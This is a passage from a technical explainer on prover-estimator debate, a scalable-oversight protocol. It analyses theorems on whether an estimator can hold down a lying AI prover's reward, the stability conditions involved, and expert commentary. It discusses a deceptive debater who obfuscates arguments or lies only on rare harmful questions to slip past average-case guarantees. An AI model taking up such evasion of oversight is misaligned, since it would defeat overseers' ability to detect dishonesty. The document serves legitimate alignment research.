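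This doesn't help with factoring, where doubling the effort usually yields nothing. Relying on planted questions would require showing that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that Bob can exploit, and nobody in the discussion knew how to show that. The reply did mention a different protocol "with better properties", presumably the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in 2025.

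## Can a debater defeat a false argument without locating its error?

A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. An experienced reviewer can be almost sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. In the recursive debates described so far, an honest Bob in the reviewer's position has to guess, because the rules require him to name a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and Irving use this example to explain prover-estimator debate, in which Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to say where his probabilities are wrong and in which direction, and she gains nothing if she can't.

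Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, a Bob with limited computation can keep a lying Alice's average reward close to zero even when neither can find the error. The protocol and theorems below come from the July 2026 version, co-written with Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, which corrects the 2025 paper.

### How a round works

Alice first answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". Both use an agreed combining rule, a simple procedure that determines whether a claim is true from the answers to its subclaims. For example, the rule might require all the subclaims to be true, or only most of them.

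Each round has a current claim, and Bob has already given a probability p for it. The round then goes like this:

1. Alice says whether p is too low, about right or too high. This is her bet, b, which has the value +1, 0 or −1.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false.
4. A random source that neither debater controls draws one combination from this distribution. The combining rule determines whether the claim is true in that combination, and m is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.
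5. Alice receives the round's stake times b × (m − p), and Bob loses the same amount.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round. Bob's distribution already implies a probability for it, and this becomes the new p.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 60%, but his later distribution over its subclaims implies 80%. Alice gains 0.2 times the stake on average if she bet that 60% was too low, and loses as much if she bet that it was too high. This consistency reward depends only on whether Bob's estimates agree from one round to the next, so he can avoid a loss with false estimates that are consistent. Alice also has to bet before she sees his new distribution, so she has to predict the direction of any inconsistency.

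In the last round, the current claim is small enough for a person to judge, and that person's verdict tests Bob's estimates. The verdict is now m, and Alice's reward is still b × (m − p). If the verdict depends on part of a longer proof that Alice claims to have, a copy of her that hasn't seen the debate supplies that part, as in cross-examination.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ limits how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, followed by 1 for the human judgement. Alice also earns a small opening reward, here 1/256, if a random "yes" or "no", drawn with Bob's opening probability, matches her answer.

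The growing stakes protect an honest Alice. A dishonest Bob could keep his estimates consistent for several rounds and move toward the truth only near the end, but because the stakes are higher by then, Alice gains more than she lost earlier.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob knows that the whole claim is false, perhaps from a test like those that show a number is composite without finding its factors, so he opens by giving the claim probability 0.

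His distribution has to cover all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of true and false subclaims. He gives 10% to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim, and 0% to the others. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, yet the probability that all ten are true is 0, as he said at the start. His answers are therefore consistent, so the consistency check doesn't help Alice.

Separate probabilities for the ten subclaims would not be enough. If the rules treated ten estimates of 90% as independent, all ten subclaims would come out true 35% of the time. Alice could then bet that Bob's opening estimate of 0 was too low and gain 0.35 times the stake on average, even though each of his 90% estimates was reasonable.

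Alice next picks a subclaim at random and bets on Bob's 90%. If a human judge decides it straight away, and correctly, her payoffs are as follows:

| Alice's bet on the 90% | Subclaim is true (90% of cases) | Subclaim is false (10% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | gains 0.1 | loses 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 |
| Too high | loses 0.1 | gains 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0 |

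Saying "about right" also earns nothing, so no bet helps her. Bob has neither found the false subclaim nor tried to.

Alice can also keep splitting. Suppose she divides the subclaim she picked into ten smaller ones in the same way, so that all ten are true if it is true and exactly one is false if it isn't. Bob gives 90% to "all ten are true" and 1% to each of the ten ways that one could be false. This matches his earlier estimate that the subclaim she picked is 90% likely to be true, and it makes each smaller subclaim 99% likely to be true. After another split, the figure is 99.9%. Bob's estimate gets closer to the truth on nearly every path. It is badly wrong on the rare path that leads to the error, but Alice can't choose that path on purpose.

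In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice could answer Bob's proof by claiming that it contained a hidden mistake. In prover-estimator debate, Bob makes no arguments, so Alice has none to cast doubt on. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, treats this as a loss too. One of its open questions is whether an improved protocol could restore counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation.

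### If Alice can do better than guess

Now suppose Alice has a vague sense of where the error is, so the subclaim she finds most suspicious is the false one 30% of the time. If Bob still gives every subclaim a 90% probability, she bets "too high" on her pick and gains 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2 on average.

Bob can use Alice's own judgement to prevent this. The theorem assumes that both debaters can call the same set of functions, which represents two copies of one model with the same heuristics. Bob can therefore run Alice's strategy and see which subclaim it picks. He lowers his probability for that subclaim to 70% and raises the other nine to about 92%, so that his probabilities still add up to exactly one false subclaim. Her bet now earns 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0 on average. Bob still doesn't know where the error is, but his probabilities account for everything Alice can tell about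 it.

To do this, he needed the 30% figure. He can run Alice's strategy to see which subclaim she would pick, but not how often her picks are right. To measure that, someone would have to know which subclaims are false.

### The soundness theorem

The soundness half of Theorem 6.1 covers every strategy available to Alice. Let n be the length of the question in bits, q the number of subclaims per split and d the number of rounds of splitting. For every Alice and every η above 0, there is a Bob such that

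Alice's average payoff < P(her answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The probability and the average are over a fixed distribution of questions. Bob is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), and each of its gates may query Alice's strategy.

The first term comes from the opening reward, which is worth 1/ρ^(d+1) to Alice if her answers are always right and nothing if they are always wrong. In the second case she can earn at most η, whether or not her argument is obfuscated, whether or not anyone can decide its subclaims, and however sensitive its conclusion is to small errors. An honest Alice does face restrictions of this kind, because her argument has to earn the reward.

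Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. This is true only in the sense of complexity theory, where fixed factors don't count. With ten subclaims, q·2^(3q) alone is about 10 billion. The value of η also has to be far below 1/ρ^(d+1), since otherwise the bound barely separates a liar from an honest debater. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 1,000-bit question, setting η to 1% of the opening reward gives a circuit size of about 6 × 10^22, before any constant that the O notation hides. The full tree of this debate has only 1,000 end points, so Bob could check them all far more cheaply. (The theorem gives an upper limit, and a much smaller Bob may exist.)

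The result is meant for arguments that are extremely long when written out in full. Choosing the depth d so that ρ^(d+1) = n makes the size of Bob's computation grow roughly as n³, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on q. Writing out the full argument takes n^c steps for some exponent c, so Bob's computation grows more slowly than the full argument when c is above 3.

### How the proof constructs Bob

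The proof uses a concept that Dwork et al. introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain for every day of the year. A sceptic sees the forecasts next to a column that lists whether it rained each day, and has to say whether the column is the real record or a set of random draws from the forecasts. The forecasts are outcome-indistinguishable if no test in a given class tells the two apart by more than a small margin. A forecaster can achieve this without knowing on which days it will rain. If the class includes every efficient test, the sceptic can't refute the forecasts by observation.

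In the debate, Bob makes the forecasts and the true answers to the subclaims are the weather. For each test f, the proof requires

|average of f with true answers − average of f with answers drawn from Bob's distribution| < δ

The tests are small computations that may run Alice's strategy, and one of them calculates her reward. So her average reward is nearly the same whether the random source uses Bob's distribution or the truth.

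The proof constructs such a Bob by online gradient descent. This method starts with a distribution that gives every combination the same probability, then repeatedly looks for a test that distinguishes the current distribution from the truth and makes a small correction.

Suppose that on every question, exactly one of two subclaims is false. Bob starts by giving 25% to each of the four combinations of true and false. One test checks whether both subclaims are true, which happens 25% of the time under Bob's distribution and never in the true answers. A correction of size 0.2 lowers "both true" from 25% to 5%. The probabilities then add up to 80%, so the method adds 5 percentage points to each, leaving "both true" at 10% and the other three combinations at 30%. Further corrections, with smaller steps, bring "both true" and "both false" close to zero. If no test can tell which subclaim is false,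 the other two combinations each end up near 50%.

A standard theorem about gradient descent shows that the number of corrections is at most proportional to 2^q/δ². After those corrections, no test in the class distinguishes Bob's distribution from the truth by δ or more. The limit doesn't depend on the number of questions or the size of the debaters' networks, which is partly why Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their own version of the method. An earlier algorithm by Dwork and co-authors scales better with the number of combinations, but adds a factor that, for neural networks, is about as large as the number of weights.

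Bob also has to withstand a debate of many rounds. The proof constructs his strategy from the top down, because the claims that come up in a round depend on what both debaters did earlier. It then limits Alice's reward in each round in two steps:

1. Bob's distribution over the current subclaims is indistinguishable from the truth. If the random source drew the true answers instead, Alice's average reward would change by less than δ.
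2. With the true answers, the combining rule gives the true answer for the current claim. Alice's reward would then be a bet on Bob's earlier probability for that claim, settled by the truth. That probability came from a distribution that was also indistinguishable from the truth, so this bet earns her less than δ.

Together, these limit Alice's gain to less than 2δ per round. Her opening reward can exceed its proper value by at most another δ, and in the last round the human verdict serves as the true answer. Over the whole debate, Alice can therefore gain around 2dδ from Bob's mistakes. Setting δ to about η/(2d) reduces this to η.

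The factors in Bob's size come from these steps:

- The method makes up to about 2^q/δ² corrections, and the choice of δ turns 1/δ² into about 4d²/η².
- Each correction evaluates a test for all 2^q combinations.
- Each evaluation takes about n·q steps, some of which run Alice's strategy.
- Bob has to output his whole distribution, which adds another factor of 2^q.

The theorem treats q, the number of subclaims per split, as a small constant because the dependence on q is exponential. UK AISI asks whether any of the factors could be removed, and whether a protocol could work if Bob had no more computation than Alice.

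### A construction that nobody can run

Every correction requires knowing which test separates Bob's distribution from the truth, and in which direction. Finding this out means comparing his distribution with the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody can feasibly compute in an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their proof that "our online gradient descent algorithm cannot be run", since the truth is available only with exponential computation.

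The resulting circuit would still be small, because once the comparisons have been made, it only has to contain the list of tests and the direction of each correction. In the earlier example, it would contain the figure of 30% but not the computation needed to measure it. So the theorem proves that a small Bob who limits Alice's reward exists, but not that training or any other practical method can find him.

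A short program that prints a SHA-256 collision also exists, though nobody knows how to write it. The theorem proves more than that kind of existence. Bob's circuit is far too small to contain a refutation for each of the up to 2^n questions of length n, so it can't win by having the answers built in. But the theorem doesn't supply the kind of known recipe that Rogaway asked for, because turning a dishonest Alice into a Bob who beats her includes a step that nobody can carry out. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, anyone can write down the honest strategy.

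UK AISI lists this gap among its open problems. It considers the exponential-time algorithm in the proof "likely necessary" and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version might exist.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, asked Barnes in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post whether her doubts about the protocol came from the existence of small circuits for Bob being too weak a result to matter in practice. She replied that her main point was instead that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her 2020 report. She left open whether anyone could find Bob's circuits in practice.

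Training doesn't have the true answers to all the subclaims, but it might still find a good Bob by using the payoffs. When Alice's bets win consistently, training pushes Bob's probabilities in the direction she predicted, much as a correction in the proof does. This push comes from human judgement in the last round and from Bob's own later estimates in earlier rounds, so information about the truth has to spread upward from the small claims that people judge. The theorem doesn't show that this happens, or how many debates it would take.

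For some problems, Bob could also use questions with planted answers to measure how often Alice's guesses are right. But this brings back the difficulty from 2024 of making such questions resemble those in real debates.

Training results so far are discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of the protocol and found that Bob's calibration did not reliably improve, although they don't regard this as refuting the theory.

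Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because the payoff stays below a known threshold if she can't defend correct answers. This works only if Bob plays almost as well as he can. A badly trained Bob makes mistakes that a lying Alice can exploit, which may raise her payoff to that of an honest Alice. Developers therefore can't tell whether a high payoff means training has succeeded unless they have separate evidence that Bob plays well.

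### Why the guarantee holds only on average

On a single question, Bob's 90% can't be exactly right. The subclaim is either true or false, so he is off by either 0.1 or 0.9. His probabilities can be indistinguishable from the truth only over many questions.

Suppose Alice always picks the fourth of her ten subclaims and bets that 90% is too low. Over ten questions, the false subclaim is in a different position each time. She gains 0.1 on nine of the questions and loses 0.9 on the other, for a total of zero. But on those nine questions she gained even though her answer was wrong. The payoff of one debate is thus weak evidence about whether Alice's answer was right, and someone with only one important question can't rely on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the payoffs reward correct answers on average, which is what training needs, but they acknowledge that they don't show the judge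 can tell on every question which debater is correct.

The average also depends on the distribution of questions. Suppose one question in 10,000 gives Alice an opportunity to do serious harm, and she lies only on those questions. Even if she gained the full stake of 1 each time, her average payoff would rise by only 0.0001, which may fall within the η that the theorem allows, depending on how the parameters were set. A developer worried about rare questions would have to make them common in training, which requires knowing what they look like.

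### Alice commits first

The theorem guarantees a good Bob for every Alice, but not a single Bob who is good against all of them. It fixes Alice's strategy, constructs tests from that strategy and then produces a Bob who passes them. Another Alice might be able to apply tests that this Bob fails.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as a Stackelberg equilibrium, a concept for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies to it. Alice is the leader. In equilibrium, Bob's strategy is a best reply to hers, and hers is the best for her given that he will reply this way. In an α-approximate equilibrium, neither player could gain more than α by choosing a better strategy.

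By Theorem 6.2, Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every such equilibrium if α is small enough and an honest Alice can defend her answers on all but a tiny fraction of questions. The proof compares what she earns by lying with what she could earn honestly. Let R = 1/ρ^(d+1) be the opening reward, ε a small error allowance, and γ the fraction of questions Alice answers wrongly.

1. If she answered honestly, she would earn at least (1 − 2ε)R on average, whatever Bob does.
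2. With a fraction γ of wrong answers, there is a Bob who limits her to (1 − γ)R + η. The actual Bob may fall short of the best reply by α, so she earns at most (1 − γ)R + η + α.
3. In equilibrium, switching to honesty can't gain her more than α. Therefore (1 − 2ε)R is at most (1 − γ)R + η + 2α.
4. Rearranging gives γ ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)/R. With η equal to εR and α below εR, γ is less than 5ε.

If ε is 1%, Alice answers fewer than 5% of the questions wrongly, but α must be less than 1% of the opening reward. In the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, that limit is about 0.00004, while the stake on the human verdict is 1. The guarantee therefore applies only if training brings both debaters extremely close to optimal play, and each additional round divides the limit by ρ again.

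This is still a partial improvement on older recursive debate. If Bob picks subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims per split and three rounds, he needs about 1,000 debates on average to reach a single error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol produces a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d, or about 64 here if the constant is 1.

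They also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Alice then learns from debates against an opponent who has already adapted to her current strategy, which is roughly what the leader-follower equilibrium requires. In the code review example, Bob would become good at judging this programmer's changes before the programmer's habits changed.

Li and colleagues, whose 2026 paper shares several authors with the corrected version, see both the average-case guarantee and the leader-follower equilibrium as weaknesses. They note that Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, and they expect training to be much more stable when each player has one strategy that works against every opponent.

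Their own protocol gives Bob such a strategy. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He calculates the probabilities for this choice from the combining rule and the answers Alice claims for her subclaims, so he doesn't need to know the true answers or her strategy. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of a large set of studies support her conclusion, and a majority would be enough. If the conclusion is false, at most half of them support it, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the studies. That is at least a quarter of the two thirds she relies on, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim at random.

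The guarantee holds for each question separately, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues had expected an average-case analysis to be unavoidable. Li and colleagues achieve it for the same class of problems by changing how Bob wins. In their version, Bob can answer the argument with ten subclaims that must all be true by objecting that a single error would overturn the conclusion, without estimating how likely any subclaim is to be false.

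## Which true arguments does prover-estimator debate fail to reward?

The estimates that protect Bob against a hidden error also work against an argument that has no error. Suppose Alice defends a true claim by splitting it into ten necessary steps, all of them true. Bob still starts by rating the claim 0% likely to be true and spreads his doubt evenly, as he did when one step was false. He rates each step 90% likely and, after two more ten-way splits, each smaller claim 99.9% likely. His estimates are consistent from round to round, so Alice earns nothing until a person confirms the last small claim. She then collects 0.1% of the stake for betting that 99.9% was too low.

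With the stakes from the earlier example, her reward is 0.001. If Bob had opened truthfully, she would have received the opening reward of 1/256, or about 0.004. With a hundred steps per split instead of ten, she earns 0.000001, hardly more than a liar gets. Bob can reduce her reward this way without knowing whether the argument is sound.

Soundness holds for every kind of argument, so false answers still earn almost no reward, but completeness is weaker because some true answers also earn almost none. The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes the true arguments that avoid this problem, which must meet one condition on what Alice knows and another on the shape of her argument.

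### What Alice has to know

The first condition is A-provability, where A is the set of functions that the debaters can call. It requires a single function in A to answer the original question, every subclaim in the tree below it, and every piece of the underlying proof that the claims at the bottom of the tree refer to.

Alice has to pick the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong and bet in the right direction, so she needs the true answer to each subclaim she raises, including those the debate never reaches. If she can't answer some of them, Bob can put his errors there.

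Alice can know that a claim is true and still fail this condition. For example, she can be sure that RSA-2048 has a prime factor smaller than itself, because a primality test shows that it is composite. If she splits this claim into "there is one below X" and "there is one at or above X", she may not know the answer to either part. The theorem's guarantee then doesn't cover her argument, even though the claim is true and the split is valid. She would have to argue from the primality test instead.

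In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving gave another reason for the condition. Without it, a trick from algebra could make any argument look robust. For example, if a table has two entries, 3 and 5, the line 3 + 2x gives them at x = 0 and x = 1. Someone who falsely claims that the second entry is 6 has to defend the line 3 + 3x. In arithmetic modulo 101, the two lines agree at x = 0 and differ at the other 100 values of x, so almost any spot check finds an error.

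The same trick works for a table with 2^n entries, using a polynomial in n variables over a large enough range of numbers, and it produces plenty of evidence. But no debater could supply that evidence, because a typical value of the polynomial depends on all the entries, and a debater that doesn't know some of them can't compute it.

### How far a small error can reach

The second condition is stability. Bob may choose any distribution over answers to the subclaims in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and he may correlate the errors however he likes. The split is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε.

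If Alice's argument satisfies both conditions, with the stakes growing by the same factor ρ in each round, her average reward is at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is again the number of rounds of splitting. This holds against every Bob, including one with unlimited computation. If each condition fails on at most 1% of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98% of them.

Alice's strategy is simple. She bets "too low" if the current claim is true and "too high" if it is false, and then picks the subclaim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the stakes are again 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1, with ρ = 4. Bob opens at 36%, an error of 64 percentage points, and tries to hide it:

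1. The random draw now matches Alice's "yes" only 36% of the time. This costs her 0.64/256 = 0.0025 of the opening reward.
2. To stay consistent in the first split, Bob needs the conclusion to fail 64% of the time. By stability, he must be off by at least 16 points on some subclaim. Alice picks that one.
3. In the second split he must be off by at least 4 points somewhere, and in the third by at least 1 point.
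4. A person judges the last claim. Bob is off by 1 point at a stake of 1, so Alice gains 0.01.

Bob has won 0.0025 from Alice and lost 0.01 to her. If he had returned to accurate estimates earlier, in the second split, Alice would have won 0.01 from her bet on the 16-point error at a stake of 1/16. In the third split, she would have won the same amount from a 4-point error at a stake of 1/4. The stakes grow exactly as fast as stability lets Bob shrink his error, so he gains nothing by choosing when to return to accurate estimates.

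Bob profits from lying if the argument is less stable than the stakes assume. When a hundred steps must all hold, he can support his 64-point lie with an error of only 0.64 points on each step. After two more splits, the error is 0.000064 points. He then loses 0.00000064 when the human verdict arrives, far less than the 0.0025 he gained at the start.

The people who run the debate choose ρ in advance. Setting it high admits many true arguments that a low value would exclude, but it also makes the reward for honesty too small to provide much training signal.

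### Majorities and chains

Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 300 studies support it, and 200 do. To make the conclusion fail, Bob has to treat at least 50 of those 200 as not supporting the claim. If he wants it to fail with probability 20%, he can spread that 20% evenly over all sets of 50 supporting studies. Each supporting study is in a quarter of those sets, so his probability for each one is off by 5 percentage points. He can't do better, because overturning the conclusion always means treating at least a quarter of the 200 as not supporting the claim, so ρ is 4.

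The rule alone doesn't fix this number. It also depends on how the evidence actually turns out:

| Studies that support the claim, out of 300 | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 2 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 |
| 165 | 15 | 11 |
| 151 | 1 | 151 |

In the last row, Alice is right by one study, so her claim would be false if any one of the supporting studies failed to support it. Li and colleagues give the example of 50 out of 99 papers, where an honest Bob would have to check all 50. Under their rules, Alice loses such a debate even if she is right.

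A true conjunction, in which all q steps must hold, is always in that position. For each step, Bob gives probability ε to the case where only that step is false, so the conclusion fails with probability q·ε. The probability that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities, so he can't do better than q·ε, and ρ equals q.

Mathematical proofs have this form, and so does the most obvious way to split any computation, which is to claim that both halves of its transcript are correct. For a transcript of T steps, this takes log₂ T rounds with ρ = 2, so the guaranteed reward is 1/(2T), or one in two million for a million steps. Larger splits lower the guarantee further, to 1/(10T) for a ten-way split. A judge with no debaters who checks one random step has a 1/T chance of finding a single error. For a plain proof, the theorem therefore guarantees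 a signal no stronger than random checking.

An argument about a conjunction is fragile only when the conjunction is true. Suppose Alice says that a long proof is wrong and knows which step fails. To rate the proof as correct, Bob has to rate that step as correct too, so his error on the step is at least as large as his error on the conclusion. For this split ρ is 1, and Alice can pursue the false step through every level of the debate. Her short refutation is therefore about as stable as an argument can be. The protocol instead disadvantages a debater who correctly says that a long proof has no flaw.

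### When is it fair to distrust a fragile argument?

The case for requiring stability is strongest when the evidence is uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to scientific meta-analyses, which typically check whether the conclusion holds when each study is left out in turn. Li and colleagues think one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and fails if one step changes. *How to Avoid Debate* defends a similar condition for proofs by a single system.

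Human error supports them, because small mistakes in judging the steps add up over a long chain, whichever protocol examines it.

But this doesn't cover proofs and programs, where people or computers can check each step almost perfectly and every step still matters. One wrong sign can invalidate an otherwise correct proof, so a true argument may be fragile through no fault of the person making it.

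### Fractional block sensitivity

Complexity theorists already had a name for stability. Li and colleagues cite Kulkarni and Tal (2016), who connected it to the number of queries a randomised verifier needs to check an untrusted proof.

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing their true answers, and no others, changes the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be assigned to the sensitive blocks if no weight is negative and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

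For example, a claim might be decided by a majority vote of three subclaims. If all three are true, a sensitive block must contain at least two of them. Each subclaim is in two of the three pairs, so giving each pair weight ½ uses up every subclaim's allowance of 1, and the total is 1.5. If only two are true, each of those two is a sensitive block by itself and can have weight 1, so the total is 2.

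This is the same quantity as ρ, because multiplying the weights by ε turns them into Bob's probabilities. If he may be off by 1% on each subclaim, he can give each pair a 0.5% chance of being false, and the conclusion then fails with probability 1.5%. The constraint on the weights becomes the limit on his error for each subclaim, and the total weight becomes the probability he gives to the conclusion failing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

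Finding the best weights is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual here puts weights on the subclaims instead and minimizes their total, subject to each sensitive block having total weight at least 1. For three true subclaims, the best choice is ½ on each, and the total is again 1.5.

Li and colleagues use the dual to choose which subclaim an honest Bob picks. He applies it to the answers Alice claims and picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, which here is a third each. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of her three answers are wrong, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 2/3, which is 1/ρ. So ρ measures both how well a dishonest Bob can hide a lie about a good argument and how easily an honest Bob can find an error in a bad one by sampling.

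### How much computation does stability save?

Together, the two halves of the theorem show when recursive debate takes less work than writing everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not give the estimate below, but it uses only their formulas.

Bob's size grows as q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where η is the most a liar can gain from his mistakes. This has to be small compared with what honesty pays, and in the equilibrium theorem η is ε/ρ^(d+1), with ε now standing for that theorem's error allowance. Substituting it gives

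q · 2^(3q) · n · d² · ρ^(2d+2) / ε²

The full argument has q^d end points, and checking one takes perhaps n steps. Each further round multiplies Bob's work by about ρ² and the full argument by q. So he can come out ahead only if ρ is below roughly the square root of q. (If each end point counts as a single step and the depth is chosen so that ρ^(d+1) = n, the limit drops to about the cube root.)

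A conjunction can't meet this condition, because its ρ is q. A two-thirds majority meets it if there are more than 16 subclaims. With 30 subclaims, 20 of them true, each round multiplies Bob's work by 16 and the size of the full argument by 30. But Bob's work starts with a factor of 2^(3q), which is 2^90, or about 10^27. With ε at 1%, and ignoring the constant in the O notation, it takes about 140 rounds for the full argument to become as large as Bob's work. By then the full argument has more than 10^206 end points and the guaranteed reward for honesty is around 10^−85.

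Adding more studies doesn't help. Going from 30 to 300 leaves ρ at 4 and widens the gap per round, but it also multiplies the fixed factor by about 10^244.

These figures come from an upper limit on Bob's size, and a trained model might be far smaller. But they do show that the theorem's saving is asymptotic and would begin only at sizes far beyond any practical debate.

A protocol can rely on stability without requiring the square root. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d per debate, so ρ only has to be below q. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, 293 debates give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. By comparison, the full tree has 970,299 endpoints if each split has 99 subclaims.

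### The first version and its correction

The June 2025 preprint of the paper used a different definition of stability, and its main theorem contained an error, according to the July 2026 version. In the preprint's protocol, Bob took the subclaims in order and gave each a probability conditional on how the previous ones had come out.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the definition allows Bob | Less than ε on each conditional probability, whatever came out before | At most ε on each subclaim overall, correlated in any way |
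| Stability the theorem requires | ρ = 1/2 | Any ρ, but a larger one lowers the reward |
| Growth of the stakes per round | 8/ε | ρ |
| Honest Alice's average reward | At least (1 − ε)/n | At least 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Bob's size, up to a constant | q·2^(2q)·n·d²/η² | q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² |

The change in the first row matters most. Suppose 99 studies all support a claim, and the claim stands if a majority of them hold up. Bob says there is a 98% chance that they all hold up and a 2% chance that 50 of them, chosen at random, fail. Each study then has only about a 1% chance of failing, but the conclusion has a 2% chance of failing.

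The old definition doesn't cover this Bob, because it only describes what happens when no conditional probability is off by more than ε, and once one study has failed, he considers the next one 50% likely to fail. The definition does imply that he must be far off somewhere, but that may be on a branch that comes up in 2% of draws, which is little use to an honest Alice in the other 98%. Under the new definition, his correlated errors count in full, and ρ for this argument is 99/50, or about 2.

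With the old definition, ρ could be below 1, so errors could shrink on the way up the tree. The new definition rules this out whenever some combination of wrong answers overturns the conclusion, because Bob can give that combination probability ε. Each subclaim is then off by at most ε, and the conclusion is off by ε too.

The preprint also contained a theorem about how to construct stable arguments. It assumes that each human judgement rests on s independent pieces of evidence, each almost certain to point to the right answer. The construction replaces each judgement with a majority vote over its s pieces, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The preprint claimed that the new argument would be stable with ρ = 1/2 if s was large enough, with the required s growing exponentially with the depth of the debate.

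The corrected theorem doesn't rely on this result, which could not apply unchanged because ρ = 1/2 is no longer attainable. Independence kept the errors from accumulating, but Bob can now correlate them. A lopsided majority still gives a low ρ, whether or not the evidence is independent, because many pieces of evidence have to fail before the conclusion does.

The old construction was also far from practical. For an argument of n^c steps, each split needed a number of subclaims proportional to c·(8/ε)^c. That is about 1.5 million when ε = 10%, c = 3 and the constant of proportionality is 1. Bob's size also contained the factor 2^(2q).

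Independence still matters for whether the human verdicts are right. The preprint warned that the debate can't verify independence, and that anyone who used the majority construction would need it for safety as well as usefulness. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed post, gives an example of the danger. If every piece of evidence is wrong on the same 1% of occasions, a vote among a thousand pieces is also wrong 1% of the time. Checking the pieces one by one would not reveal this. The arithmetic is correct, and changing the definition of stability doesn't remove the problem. If people would overlook the same flaw in all 300 studies, they will also overlook it in a debate that ends in their verdict on one study.

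Guan and Hou based their training experiment on the first version. To reflect the stability requirement, they had a language model check each final claim several times and took the majority vote. This reduces the model's random errors but doesn't make the splits higher up less sensitive, so an honest prover could still have had an argument that one false subclaim would overturn.

### Barnes, Irving and Pfau on what was solved

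In her June 2025 comments, Barnes called the formal work a big accomplishment but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title's claim to avoid obfuscation a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

Pfau was less sure. He suggested that Barnes might have known all along that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, but he thought the result should be significant news to most other people who had followed the problem.

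Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. In their report, she and Christiano asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so they never claimed that soundness was out of reach.

In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, a good Bob in prover-estimator debate keeps the reward for the false argument about factors near zero. But the honest side's proof of the primality test is a chain of lemmas that must all hold, so he can treat it in almost the same way, and the honest side gets very little reward for being right. The protocol doesn't use the debaters' ability to judge lemmas quickly, which is the difference Barnes wanted a protocol to detect.

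Pfau's point holds for readers who had believed that a liar could always win by obfuscating. Besides ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol rewards stable ones that are far too large for anyone to read. How much of the original problem this solves depends on how many true answers have such an argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving say in the post that they don't settle this in their paper.

When a reader asked for a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes answered that stability trades off against compactness. Adding evidence can often make an argument more stable, but it also makes the tree larger, and what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. She read the definition in the first version as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The current version admits such proofs in principle,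 but only with a reward like 1/(2T).

Pfau thought it a priority to measure how often stable arguments can be found, and he proposed a test in which debaters argue over whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. The dishonest side may present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its logic doesn't help, and the honest side has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case. The test would therefore be hard for the protocol, and arguments about which experiment to run next are probably hard for the same reason.

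### Is stability necessary?
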